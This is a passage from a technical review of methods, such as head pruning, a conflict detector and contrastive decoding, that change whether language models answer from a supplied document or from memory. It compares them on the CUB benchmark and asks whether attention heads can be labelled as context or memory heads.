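A small attention penalty raised Llama's accuracy from 55.2% with λ at 0 to 64.4% at 0.1, but larger penalties lowered it to 48.2% at 0.5 and about 20% at 0.7. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* attributes the decline to excessive focus on the conflicting text. But a larger λ also reduces the weight on predicting the right answer, so the model may instead have learned less from its examples.

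### What the detector gets wrong

ProbeRAG trains its detector on MQuAKE, treating the dataset's original facts as agreeing with the model's memory and its edited facts as conflicting. For Llama, the detector was right on 97.3% of new examples from MQuAKE, 87.5% from ConFiQA, 86.7% from FaithEval and 82.2% from SQuAD. ProbeRAG keeps up to ten sentences per question. If the detector labels each sentence correctly 87.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all ten right for about 26% of questions with ten sentences.

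The labels also come from the dataset, not from tests of each model's memory, so the detector may have learned to recognize false or unusual statements in general. It could then miss conflicts where the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, such as when a model still gives Nur-Sultan as Kazakhstan's capital.

The developers did measure how much the detector's errors matter. They varied its size and the amount of training data, then compared Llama's F1 scores (overlap with the right answer) on FaithEval:

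| Detector | Detector's accuracy | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 |
| Random labels | 49.6 | 60.3 |
| Weak, 200 training examples | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| Standard, 1,000 examples | 86.7 | 74.4 |
| Strong, 5,000 examples | 87.4 | 76.3 |

Better detection went with better answers, and random tags lowered scores by only 1.4 points. This is more direct support than TruthProbe has for its probes. ProbeRAG's detector only has to label text correctly, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the vector that the probe reads. TruthProbe multiplies the output of the heads it probes, which only works if those heads influence the answer.

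The tags also helped a model that had no fine-tuning. In a separate test, exact matches rose from 38.1% for an untreated model to 55.4% for a prompt-based version with tags. ProbeRAG reached 85.9% with tags and 71.4% without. Marking conflicts in the prompt might therefore help an operator who can run the detector but can't retrain the model.

The detector's main advantage is that it could leave conflict-free prompts unchanged, but the developers report no separate score for such prompts, and all their question sets contain conflicts. The extra steps, including the calls to GPT-4o, also take time, although they run once per question, while CAD runs once per token. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o to split the passages lowered Llama's score on FaithEval from 64.4% to 59.5%.

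## An independent test on realistic questions: the CUB benchmark

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on their own choice of questions. Hagström and colleagues built CUB, the Context Utilisation Benchmark, to compare techniques on the same questions with the same scoring. They released it in May 2025 and published it in July 2026. CUB covers eleven models and seven techniques, counting the two directions of PH3 separately. None of CUB's seven authors worked on PH3, but three had helped develop a competing technique, adaptive contrastive decoding.

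Across the six models it was applied to, PH3 raised the average context usage rate by 35 points on invented one-sentence conflicts, but changed the average by less than one point on Wikipedia passages with a swapped answer.

### Three datasets, three types of context

CUB calls a text in the prompt "gold" if it supports the right answer, "conflicting" if it is relevant but supports a different answer, and "irrelevant" if it has no bearing on the question.

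| Dataset | Test prompts | Average length of the text | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 2,499 | 46 characters | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 4,945 | 1,810 characters | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| DRUID | 4,302 | 700 characters | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |

The CounterFact prompts are one-sentence conflicts like those in the earlier studies, and 80% of them concern capitals. Hagström and colleagues started from facts that Pythia-6.9B had memorized. The other ten models had memorized between 72% and 98% of these facts.

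For Natural Questions, the gold text is the original Wikipedia passage. The conflicting text is the same passage with the right answer replaced by a plausible wrong one that a language model wrote. The irrelevant text is another paragraph from the same page, chosen because a ranking model judged it closest to the question, so it resembles what a search system might return by mistake. Some of these paragraphs may actually be relevant. For each of 244 of them, about 14%, at least five of nine models switched to the right answer after reading the text.

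DRUID consists of real claims and evidence retrieved from the web. Hagström, Marjanovic and colleagues introduced it in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* because most research on how models use documents had relied on synthetic text. The model reads a claim and the evidence, then answers "True", "False", or "None" if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

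CUB labels DRUID evidence as conflicting when it does not support the fact-checkers' verdict. In 84% of these cases (2,077 of 2,479 across the development and test prompts), the evidence is insufficient and the expected answer is "None". The DRUID conflicts therefore mostly test whether a model answers "None" when the evidence is insufficient. Few are knowledge conflicts in which the text states a rival answer. The irrelevant category has only 17 test prompts (0.4% of the test set), which is too few to use.

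### The score and the tuning rule

The main measure is the binary context utilisation score (BCU), which gives each prompt 1 or 0 according to the first token of the reply. One prompt in CounterFact is "The White Stripes originated in", which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completes with "Detroit" when it gets no document:

| Context type | Sentence supplied | Answer that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
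| Gold | The White Stripes originated in Detroit. | Detroit |
| Conflicting | The White Stripes originated in Bristol. | Bristol |
| Irrelevant | Tsubasa: Reservoir Chronicle was created in Denmark. | Detroit |

On conflicting texts, the score is the context usage rate. On irrelevant texts, it is the share of prompts on which the model keeps the answer it gives without a document, whether or not that answer is true. Given the sentence about Denmark, the unmodified Qwen model correctly answered "Michigan" for the band's origin but scored 0, because it gives a different answer without a document. Hagström and colleagues also report accuracy against the true answer.

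A second score measures how much the text changes the probability of the expected token. If the probability rises from p to q, the score is (q − p) / (1 − p), and if it falls from p to q, the score is (q − p) / p. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.5, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 scores −0.75. This score mostly shows the same trends as the BCU score, so the figures below are BCU scores unless labelled as accuracy.

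Each dataset has a further 198 prompts for tuning, 66 of each context type. Unless a technique has its own tuning procedure, Hagström and colleagues pick the settings with the highest average score over the three types. This is meant to stop a technique from doing well on one type at the expense of another. But it can favour settings that make a model ignore its documents, because such a model scores 100% on irrelevant texts. This happened with one of the contrastive-decoding techniques, so they tuned it on gold passages instead.

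### How the techniques ran

PH3 ranks heads by path patching and prunes the ones that work against the desired answer. CUB tests a "+context" version, meant to make the model follow the supplied text, and a "+memory" version, meant to make it keep its own answer. Hagström and colleagues identified the heads using CounterFact facts that each model recalls, then tuned which heads to prune, and how many, for each dataset separately.

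The CUB paper rates PH3 as needing a lot of computation to tune, because of the head search, but little to run, because pruning adds none. Fine-tuning gets the same two ratings. Contrastive decoding takes more computation to run, and checking by several agents takes the most.

PH3 ran on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. It couldn't run on Command A, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini because the researchers reached those models only through their providers' interfaces. The two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models have public weights but no PH3 results, possibly because path patching at that size would have taken a lot of computation.

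The other five techniques work as follows:

- Fine-tuning uses LoRA to train each model to follow relevant texts and to answer from memory when the text is irrelevant or missing. Only about 6% of the training examples contain a false text.
- Prompting picks the best of up to 12 prompts for each model and dataset.
- The multi-agent technique asks the model whether the text is relevant. If not, the model answers without it. Otherwise it answers, checks its answer against the text and revises it if needed. This works only with instruction-tuned models.
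- Contextual information-entropy constraint decoding (COIECD) is a form of contrastive decoding that tries to intervene only when it detects a conflict.
- Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) weighs the predictions with and without the text by how uncertain they are, so that an unhelpful text counts for less.

### Results

The table gives the average score of the six unmodified models, in percent, and the change in points under each technique, calculated from the study's scores for each model. The multi-agent row covers only the two instruction-tuned models, compared with their own unmodified scores. The table omits gold texts in CounterFact because every model scored close to 100% on them with and without the techniques.

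| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, gold | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant | DRUID, gold | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9 | 83.7 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 22.8 | 79.4 | 29.9 |
| PH3 +context | +35.2 | −33.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.5 | +8.5 |
| PH3 +memory | −19.1 | +0.4 | −9.4 | −9.3 | +0.1 | −18.2 | −0.7 |
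| Fine-tuning | +25.3 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +7.0 | +2.0 | −19.6 |
| Prompting | +47.4 | −10.0 | +3.3 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.8 | −3.7 |
| Multi-agent (two models) | −10.7 | +14.6 | −5.9 | −7.7 | +29.6 | −16.1 | +4.1 |
| COIECD | −9.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +2.7 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| ACD | −34.5 | +9.7 | −3.4 | −4.3 | +16.9 | −7.0 | −2.7 |

On CounterFact, PH3 +context gained almost exactly as much on conflicting sentences as it lost on irrelevant ones. The clearest case is the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its context usage rate on conflicting sentences rose from 36.0% to 96.3%, while its score on irrelevant sentences fell from 79.0% to 16.7%, meaning that an unrelated sentence changed the pruned model's answer on five prompts out of six. According to an earlier version of the study, which covered nine models, PH3 brought every model to a perfect score on conflicting CounterFact sentences. In the current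 results, three of the six models score above 96%, and the others reach 90%, 84% and 43%.

On the conflicting passages of Natural Questions, PH3 +context lowered the score in five of the six models. Only Pythia-6.9B improved, from 43.9% to 46.3%.

The average gain on DRUID comes almost entirely from the two base Qwen models. In the 7B model, the score on conflicting evidence rose from 23.6% to 50.1%, while the score on gold evidence fell from 91.8% to 83.4%. The 1.5B model gained 29 points on conflicting evidence and lost 21 on gold evidence. Since most DRUID conflicts call for "None", the two models seem to have become more inclined to give that answer rather than better at reading the evidence. Both models' overall scores still rose, by about 11 points in the 7B model. In the other four models, the score on conflicting evidence changed by between −6 and +4 points.

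PH3 +memory was meant to protect models against irrelevant texts, but it barely changed their scores on such texts in CounterFact or Natural Questions. It also lowered scores on gold texts the most. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.8% to 3.1% on gold DRUID evidence, and the base 1.5B model fell from 44.0% to 19.4% on gold Natural Questions passages.

Of the other techniques, prompting did best on CounterFact conflicts and was the only one to improve scores on all three types of text in Natural Questions, though only by about 3 points each. ACD and the multi-agent technique helped most against irrelevant passages, but both made models follow conflicting ones less. One weakness of the multi-agent technique is that a model may treat false statements as irrelevant. For this reason, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B accepted just 11% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences when asked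 only whether they were relevant. COIECD did not change any of the base Qwen2.5-7B's scores, probably because its tuned setting switched it off.

### Are the CounterFact gains inflated by the data or by the prompt?

Hagström and colleagues conclude that many techniques show inflated gains on simple synthetic data. They acknowledge that part of the inflation comes from a weak starting point. Their default CounterFact prompt contains only the supplied sentence and the sentence to complete (plus a one-line instruction for the instruction-tuned models), whereas the default prompts for the other two datasets include instructions and two worked examples. On CounterFact, changing the prompt alone brought the six models to an average context usage rate of 97%, compared with 85% under PH3. They ask whether some techniques only repair the effects of a poor prompt. For PH3, that possibility fits Jin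 and colleagues' own results, in which an instruction did nearly as well as pruning on the one-sentence capitals task.

The datasets also differ in how much conflict there is to resolve. Replacing a gold text with a conflicting one lowers the unmodified models' scores by 49 points on CounterFact but by only 7 on Natural Questions. Most failures on the altered Wikipedia passages in Natural Questions would therefore probably have happened with the original passages too, because the model didn't find the answer or started its reply differently. A technique that only weakens the model's memorized answer can't fix these failures, so even a perfect one would gain about 7 points. Some of the 7-point drop may come from faulty passages, since the researchers found about 10% of the conflicts they inspected to be unusable.

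The gap is wider in larger models, at 22 points in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and 30 points in GPT-4.1. Memory seems to compete more strongly with the passage in these models, so they would be a better test of head pruning, but CUB has no PH3 results for any of them.

### How much follows from the tuning rule?

If Hagström and colleagues had chosen PH3's heads by the average over all three types, they would have pruned less where pruning helped on conflicts but hurt elsewhere. Some results are hard to reconcile with that rule. Pruning 43 heads for +context lowered GPT-2 XL's overall CounterFact score from 92.5% to 81.4%, and pruning fewer would almost certainly have given a better average. The drop to 3.1% on gold DRUID evidence should also have ruled out the chosen heads, since a third of the development prompts were gold. Hagström and colleagues write that they tuned PH3 similarly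 to Jin and colleagues, so they may have tuned each direction for its own goal.

In that case, the losses on irrelevant CounterFact sentences come from the method. PH3 applies the same edit to every prompt and cannot check whether the sentence is relevant to the question. If pruning removes heads that hold back copying, the model will copy "Denmark" as readily as "Bristol". A strict average rule would probably have led to milder pruning, with a smaller loss and gain.

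The tuning on Natural Questions supports the same conclusion. For +context, it selected two heads in GPT-2 XL and one head each in the base Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned 1.5B model. If removing more of the heads found on CounterFact had made these models follow the passages, tuning for context use would presumably have selected more of them. In three of the six models, the selected heads were ones the CounterFact search had labelled as context heads, the opposite of the kind +context is supposed to remove.

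Jin and colleagues, by contrast, measured a 6.6-point gain in GPT-2 XL on their own version of Natural Questions. Their test supplied five passages and accepted the answer anywhere in the reply, whereas CUB supplies one passage and checks the first token, so both results can be correct.

The second general finding, that no technique handles all types of text well, holds for the realistic datasets but needs a qualification, because GPT-4.1 with a tuned prompt scored 100% on gold, 95.6% on conflicting and 94.0% on irrelevant sentences in CounterFact. A model can therefore both follow relevant text and ignore irrelevant text when the difference is obvious. On Natural Questions, where the irrelevant paragraph comes from the same page, GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent technique had the best overall score, 68.0%, but its score on conflicting passages fell from 54.2% to 45.7%.

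### What a defender of head pruning could reply

The strongest objection concerns how CUB applied PH3 to the Qwen models, which make up four of the six. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads, but every head that Hagström and colleagues list for the two 7B models is numbered from 0 to 3. In the 1.5B models, which have 12 heads per layer, the numbers are only 0 and 1. Qwen2.5 divides the heads in each layer into groups that share the same keys and values (the vectors that determine what a head can attend to and copy). The ranges match the number of groups per layer, which is four in the 7B models and two in the 1.5B models. The search therefore seems either to have covered only the first few heads in each layer, missing most of them, or to have treated each group as one head, pruning six or seven heads at a time. Either would be a much cruder intervention than the one Jin and colleagues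 tested.

GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B have no such groups, so their results are better evidence about the method. GPT-2 XL already followed 96% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences, which left little to improve, so Pythia-6.9B is more informative. On CounterFact, its context usage rate rose from 56.5% to 89.7%, and the pruned heads included L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, the same three that Ortu and colleagues had identified as memory heads by a different method. On Natural Questions, pruning 12 heads raised the score by 3.2 points on gold passages and 2.4 on conflicting ones, and lowered it by 1.6 on irrelevant ones. So even where the search seems to have worked as intended, pruning had a much smaller effect on real passages than on single sentences.

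A defender of the method could also object to the test's use of irrelevant texts, which Jin and colleagues had left for later work. An operator whose search system rarely returns useless passages might accept the loss on them. Hagström and colleagues also say that the technique should suit the retrieval system, but they add that operators usually can't know in advance what kind of text it will return.

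The BCU score also understates the benefit of +memory, because a model that rejects a false sentence and gives the true answer scores 0 on a conflicting text. On CounterFact, +memory raised the share of true answers on conflicting sentences, as designed, from 38% to 58% on average, and from 37% to 86% in Pythia-6.9B. This gain doesn't help an operator who wants the model to follow its documents, and the losses on gold passages remain.

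Jin and colleagues got their best results by combining PH3 with an instruction, but CUB tests each technique separately, which is a fair criticism of its CounterFact results. On the other two datasets, the default prompts already tell the model to answer from the supplied text, so PH3 was in effect combined with an instruction there, and it still added nothing on average on the altered Wikipedia passages. Moving from the unmodified base Qwen2.5-7B to the unmodified 32B version raised the overall score on Natural Questions from 54.2% to 61.2%, while pruning the 7B model lowered it to 52.8%.

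## Can a head be labelled as context or memory?

When Hagström and colleagues tuned PH3 to make models follow Wikipedia passages, it sometimes removed heads labelled "context heads", the kind it should keep. Either the tuning was noisy, or the labels, which came from a search on one-sentence conflicts, didn't apply to passages.

Strictly, calling a head in the France example a memory head implies four things. The head makes the model more likely to answer "Paris" and has no other effect that matters to the choice. It does this whether the false capital comes in a sentence or a paragraph, and however the question is worded. It keeps this role when the software changes other heads at the same time. Different scoring methods all identify it as a memory head. The table compares four of the earlier experiments on these points.

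| Experiment | Promotes one answer only? | Same effect on other prompts? | Still matters when other heads change? | Do different scores agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, head 15.7 | Raises words for many places | Edit failed outside capitals | Edited alone | Attribution gave a shortlist, scaling confirmed it |
| Ortu and colleagues, late heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B | GPT-2's heads mostly lower the supplied word | Lower true answers too | L11H10 partly replaces L10H7 | Path patching also found the Pythia heads |
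| Jin and colleagues, PH3 | Under half favoured the matching answer | Helped in 38 of 40 combinations of model and test | Worked as a pruned group | Gradient ranking did much worse |
| Li and colleagues, four heads in Gemma | One mainly favoured words that were neither city | Two of four reversed | Removing ten did less than removing three | Ranked by single removals |

No experiment meets all four conditions. Methods agree best on the three Pythia-6.9B heads, which Ortu and colleagues found by logit attribution and the CUB search found by path patching. But Campregher and colleagues showed that strengthening these heads also makes the model drop true statements, so two methods can both identify a head as important even when its label is wrong.

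### Separating the two kinds by attribution

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for two separate groups of heads. It studies the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its scoring method, AttnLRP, starts from the logit of the model's answer and works backwards through the network, giving each component a share of that logit, called its relevance. Like computing a gradient, this takes one backward pass, but AttnLRP uses special rules for steps such as normalization, which make plain gradients noisy.

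They scored every head on two kinds of prompt from NQ-Swap. In one, a passage states a false answer and the model repeats it. In the other, there is no passage and the model answers correctly from memory.

head's score = average relevance for the false answer, with the passage − average relevance for the true answer, without it

The 100 highest-scoring heads are their "in-context" heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring are their "parametric" heads. These correspond to context heads and memory heads. Llama and Mistral have 1,024 heads each, and Gemma has 672.

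As expected, zeroing 20 of Llama's context heads when a passage was supplied, or 20 of its memory heads when none was, cut recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and setting. Zeroing 100 cut it by 44% to 69%, while zeroing random heads had almost no effect. The heads also mattered on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions the researchers had not used to score heads. Zeroing 20 context heads did about as much damage as zeroing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score.

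However, the two groups are not independent. Removing memory heads hardly affected answers from a passage, but removing context heads noticeably lowered recall when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by splitting the context heads into retrieval heads, whose relevance falls on the answer in the passage, and task heads, whose relevance falls on the question. A model needs to read the question even when it answers from memory, so task heads do work that recall also requires, although they are labelled as context heads.

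They then tested whether each group of heads can induce its function in a prompt that doesn't call for it. For task heads, they recorded each head's output after a biography and a question, and inserted it after another biography with no question. For memory heads, they recorded outputs on an unfinished sentence about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. For retrieval heads, they inserted a poem title into a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The table shows recall in percent, first for randomly chosen heads and then for the selected ones.

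| Heads | Successful result | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Model answers the missing question | 18.0 → 94.8 | 9.5 → 88.5 | 7.5 → 88.0 |
| Memory | Model gives the other person's details | 6.7 → 38.8 | 13.0 → 44.0 | 6.8 → 34.8 |
| Retrieval | Model copies the poem title | 15.9 → 93.5 | 8.6 → 97.0 | 3.9 → 87.4 |

The memory heads had the weakest effect, and it's unclear whether they store facts. In one example, the researchers took outputs from "John Steinbeck worked as" and inserted them into a question about where Paul McCartney was born. Mistral answered "Salinas, California", Steinbeck's birthplace. The inserted outputs evidently carried Steinbeck's identity, and a later layer may have looked up where he was born, much as Lv and colleagues found that heads carry "France" to an MLP that produces "Paris".

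The researchers also used strong interventions, doubling or tripling the task heads' outputs and multiplying the retrieval heads' attention scores on the title by 1,000. The results therefore show what the heads can do under such interventions, which may differ from what they do on ordinary prompts. However, random heads given the same treatment mostly failed, so the selection did find heads with particular abilities.

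On knowledge conflicts, removing the labelled heads had the expected effect at first, but in some models removing more of them reversed it. Removing memory heads from Llama steadily raised recall of the passage's false answer, from 68.7% to 76.4% with 100 heads removed. In Mistral, it rose from 67.6% to 75.3% with 60 heads removed, then fell to 62.0% with 100, below the unmodified model. Removing 20 context heads from Gemma raised recall of the true answer from 13.3% to 27.7%, but removing 100 lowered it to 9.2%. If every head on the list had only its labelled function, removing more of them should not undo the gain.

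The score counts only positive relevance, so it can't show whether a head promotes only one answer. If a head supports the passage's answer on some prompts and opposes it on others, the score reflects only the support. The ranking also selects 100 heads of each kind whether or not there is a natural gap between the two kinds. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads inhibit answers and that heads with middling scores don't specialize in either role.

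In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a clean separation between context heads and memory heads in one model but not in another. They used GPT-4o to break reasoning problems into 3,402 short questions, each labelled with one of eight functions, including retrieval from a text and recall from memory. They then used probes to identify the heads most useful for predicting each label. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed close to the original when the researchers nearly silenced each group of heads.

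| Heads silenced | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, each group of heads mattered mainly for its own function. In Llama, silencing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than silencing the recall heads did, although a second measure of similarity reversed that order. Silencing Llama's recall heads did little to retrieval. The Atlas study found the same one-way dependence with a different dataset and scoring method. Ma and colleagues also say that a head may serve several functions, which their framework doesn't capture because it assigns each head only one.

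### What changes in wording do to the balance

In a September 2026 study, Fouilhé and colleagues measured how often 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families answer from memory rather than context, without scoring or removing any heads. They asked the question in five ways and kept the false sentence about a capital unchanged. Within one model, the share of memory answers differed by up to 95 percentage points between wordings (the abstract gives 80). Each model's largest difference was 7 to 16 points in GPT-2, 23 to 90 in Pythia, and 93 to 95 in the post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more.

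Irrelevant text also changed the answers. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered them by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral models. A coherent paragraph supporting the false answer had a more predictable effect, raising the context usage rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Post-training (further training after a model has learned to continue text) had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, it raised the share of memory answers by 41 points on average in Ministral's Instruct models and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3.

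Fouilhé and colleagues also decoded the running sum after every layer to see which answer it favoured. In all the families, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. They conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model, and that studies using one template and one dataset may overstate how general their results are. They cite Li and colleagues' role reversals as a reason to doubt Yu and colleagues' labels.

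However, an answer can flip without any head switching between context and memory. Suppose the Rome head adds 1.5 in every wording, while the Paris head adds 2.0 after one wording of the question and 0.5 after another. The answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", but both heads keep their labels. The study does support the warning that a search for heads using a wording the model always answers from the prompt may miss memory heads that would be active on another wording.

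The study also found that, without conflicting text, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. When such a model gives the context answer, it may have no competing answer from memory, so scores from those prompts are weak evidence about memory heads.

### Self-repair hides part of a head's effect

Pruning a head can understate its role in the intact network, because backup heads and other later components make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

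McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the answer, even though later layers also lost an input, which one would expect to add to the damage.

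Two responses explained the difference. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer also did so less once it had lost support. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because the model was trained without it.

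Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Pruning would then show less than half of the head's direct contribution. The amount of self-repair varied widely from word to word, and the model sometimes overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. This means no fixed correction factor would recover the true effect.

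Some self-repair comes from the final normalization step instead of a backup head. This step divides the running sum by its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, which scales up everything that remains. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the rest grows by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the head appears to contribute only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda cautiously estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In a knowledge conflict, this rescaling applies to both answers, so it can widen the gap between them but will not normally reverse it.

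Copy-suppressing heads also contribute to self-repair. McDougall and colleagues removed three heads in GPT-2 small that copy a person's name to the output, and calculated how much of the repair came from each later component:

component's share = change in its contribution / total change in all later contributions

Some backup heads start copying the name. Copy-suppressing heads do less because there is less to suppress. Both changes keep the name's logit up, but only the first kind of head has taken over the copying.

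This could distort a label in either direction. A strong context head with a good backup would look unimportant when pruned alone, and the backup would look unimportant until the strong head was gone. Rushing and Nanda argue that rankings often hold, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still rank highest after losing a large fraction of their effect. Researchers are likely to misclassify borderline heads, and PH3 probably selects many of these because it usually removes 5% of all heads.

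### Why scoring methods disagree

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Paris", and later components restore 1.4 of that when the head is removed. The head's score then depends on the scoring method and on which components restore the logit.

| Method | A later head restores 1.4 | A later MLP restores 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Path patching, with other heads frozen | 2.0 | 0.6 |
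| Pruning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Logit attribution counts only a head's direct effect, so it isn't changed by repair, in which later components compensate for a missing head. Pruning measures the effect after all later components have responded. Path patching blocks the response of backup heads but not of MLPs, which matters most in late layers. McGrath and colleagues found that attention did much of the repair after an early layer lost its output, while by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs did almost all of it.

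Gradient scores can differ from all three because they include the influence of other heads and measure the effect of a small change, whereas removing a head is a large change.

Studies that "ablate" a head may do different things to it. PH3 and the Atlas study set heads to zero. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), "knockout" means replacing a head's output with its average. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), "mean-ablate" means making a head attend equally to all tokens up to the current one, so it still copies text but doesn't select which text to copy.

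Whether a head gets a label can depend on whether researchers zero its output or replace it with its average. A head might, for example, add 2.0 to the score of every city name on every prompt about capitals. Zeroing it takes 2.0 from both "Paris" and "Rome" and may let an unrelated word win. Replacing its output with its average over such prompts changes nothing. The head can therefore look essential when zeroed and useless when averaged, and neither result shows that it is a memory head. Yu and colleagues' head 15.7 raises the scores of words for many places, and part of its effect may have a similar cause.

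Zeroing a head also disturbs the normalization step more than averaging its output or substituting an output from other text. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the words it helped most. Normalization scaled up the rest of the sum on 100% of these words after zeroing, 99% after averaging and 91% after substitution. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the logit of a word that the head supported. They recommend not zeroing heads, or else freezing the normalization during the test.

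### Useful summaries or artefacts of the prompt?

One argument for the labels is that they predict which heads matter. In the Atlas study, heads chosen on one dataset also mattered on another, while random heads did not. Pandere and colleagues found that removing five context heads from a base model lowered its context usage rate far more than removing five random heads did. An operator who edits a group of heads needs this kind of prediction, but doesn't need every head in the group to have a single function. The labels also remain useful despite the weak specialization that Dotsinski and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B, where many heads each contributed a little to the memory answer. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the Atlas study's relevance scores still identified a group of memory heads, and removing 20 to 100 of them at once clearly lowered recall when there was no passage.

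But the labels may describe the prompts as much as the heads. Rushing and Nanda note that researchers had divided the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small into "name movers" and "backup name movers" based on one task. On a wider range of text, the backups also copied names when nothing had failed, so the division came from the task. Similarly, Kahardipraja and colleagues identified task heads using questions, but those heads did not make the models translate, and the researchers had to identify another 15 for that. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) follows a model's components over time and reports that heads switch among four predefined roles, with more switching in the middle layers for facts about names than for facts about locations.

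The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly defend different claims. The ablation results support the claim that some groups of heads matter more for answering from a passage and others for answering from memory, though memory answers also depend on heads that read the question. Li and colleagues' reversals are evidence against each head having a fixed role, but that evidence is narrow. The claim that memory heads store facts has the least support, since the results would be the same if those heads only carried a person's name to a later layer.

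An experiment could separate these explanations by scoring the same heads on sentences, paragraphs and reworded questions, keeping the sign of each head's effect, and replacing outputs with averages as well as zeros. None of the four experiments in the first table did all of this.

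## What the interventions cost in fluency and accuracy

Attention heads often have more than one function, so an edit that changes one kind of answer can damage others. Jin and colleagues did not study PH3's effect on a model's other abilities, and later studies have measured only some of the side effects. In Gemma, PH3 lowered accuracy by 17 points on prompts with no conflicting text. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 61% of the heads did not hurt performance on the benchmark used to choose them, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads ruined the model.

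### Six kinds of damage

The table lists six ways an intervention can harm a model, with a measure for each and the earlier studies that measured it.

| Damage | Measure | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes less fluently | Perplexity on ordinary text, or ratings of its replies | *To Copy or Not to Copy*, for an added vector |
| It loses answers when nothing conflicts | Accuracy on clean prompts | Li and colleagues, for the memory direction; Gema and colleagues |
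| It reasons less well or ignores instructions | Benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions) and IFEval | Gema and colleagues, on IFEval |
| It gives neither the memory answer nor the context answer | Share of such replies | Jin and colleagues; both Amsterdam teams |
| It trusts wrong or irrelevant documents | Score on such documents | Hagström and colleagues, for irrelevant ones |
| It needs more computation | Runs of the model per token (one for PH3, two for JuICE, CAD and DeCoRe), and runs to find the heads | Hagström and colleagues, as ratings |

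The main experiments on memory heads and context heads scored short answers, often a single word, so they can't show whether longer replies become repetitive or confused.

Standard conflict tests also reward models for following supplied text too readily. When the text falsely gives Rome as the capital, the answer "Rome" counts as a success, although it would be a mistake if a search system had returned a bad page. To detect this problem, researchers need texts that the model should ignore, like the irrelevant ones in CUB.

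### Perplexity after heavy pruning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Damage to general language ability should raise perplexity.

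*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, October 2026) used perplexity in a study of verbatim memorization, where a model repeats its training text word for word. The study doesn't cover knowledge conflicts, but it removes far more heads than PH3 usually does and includes a random control. A passage counts as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, reproduces exactly the next 16, 32 or 50.

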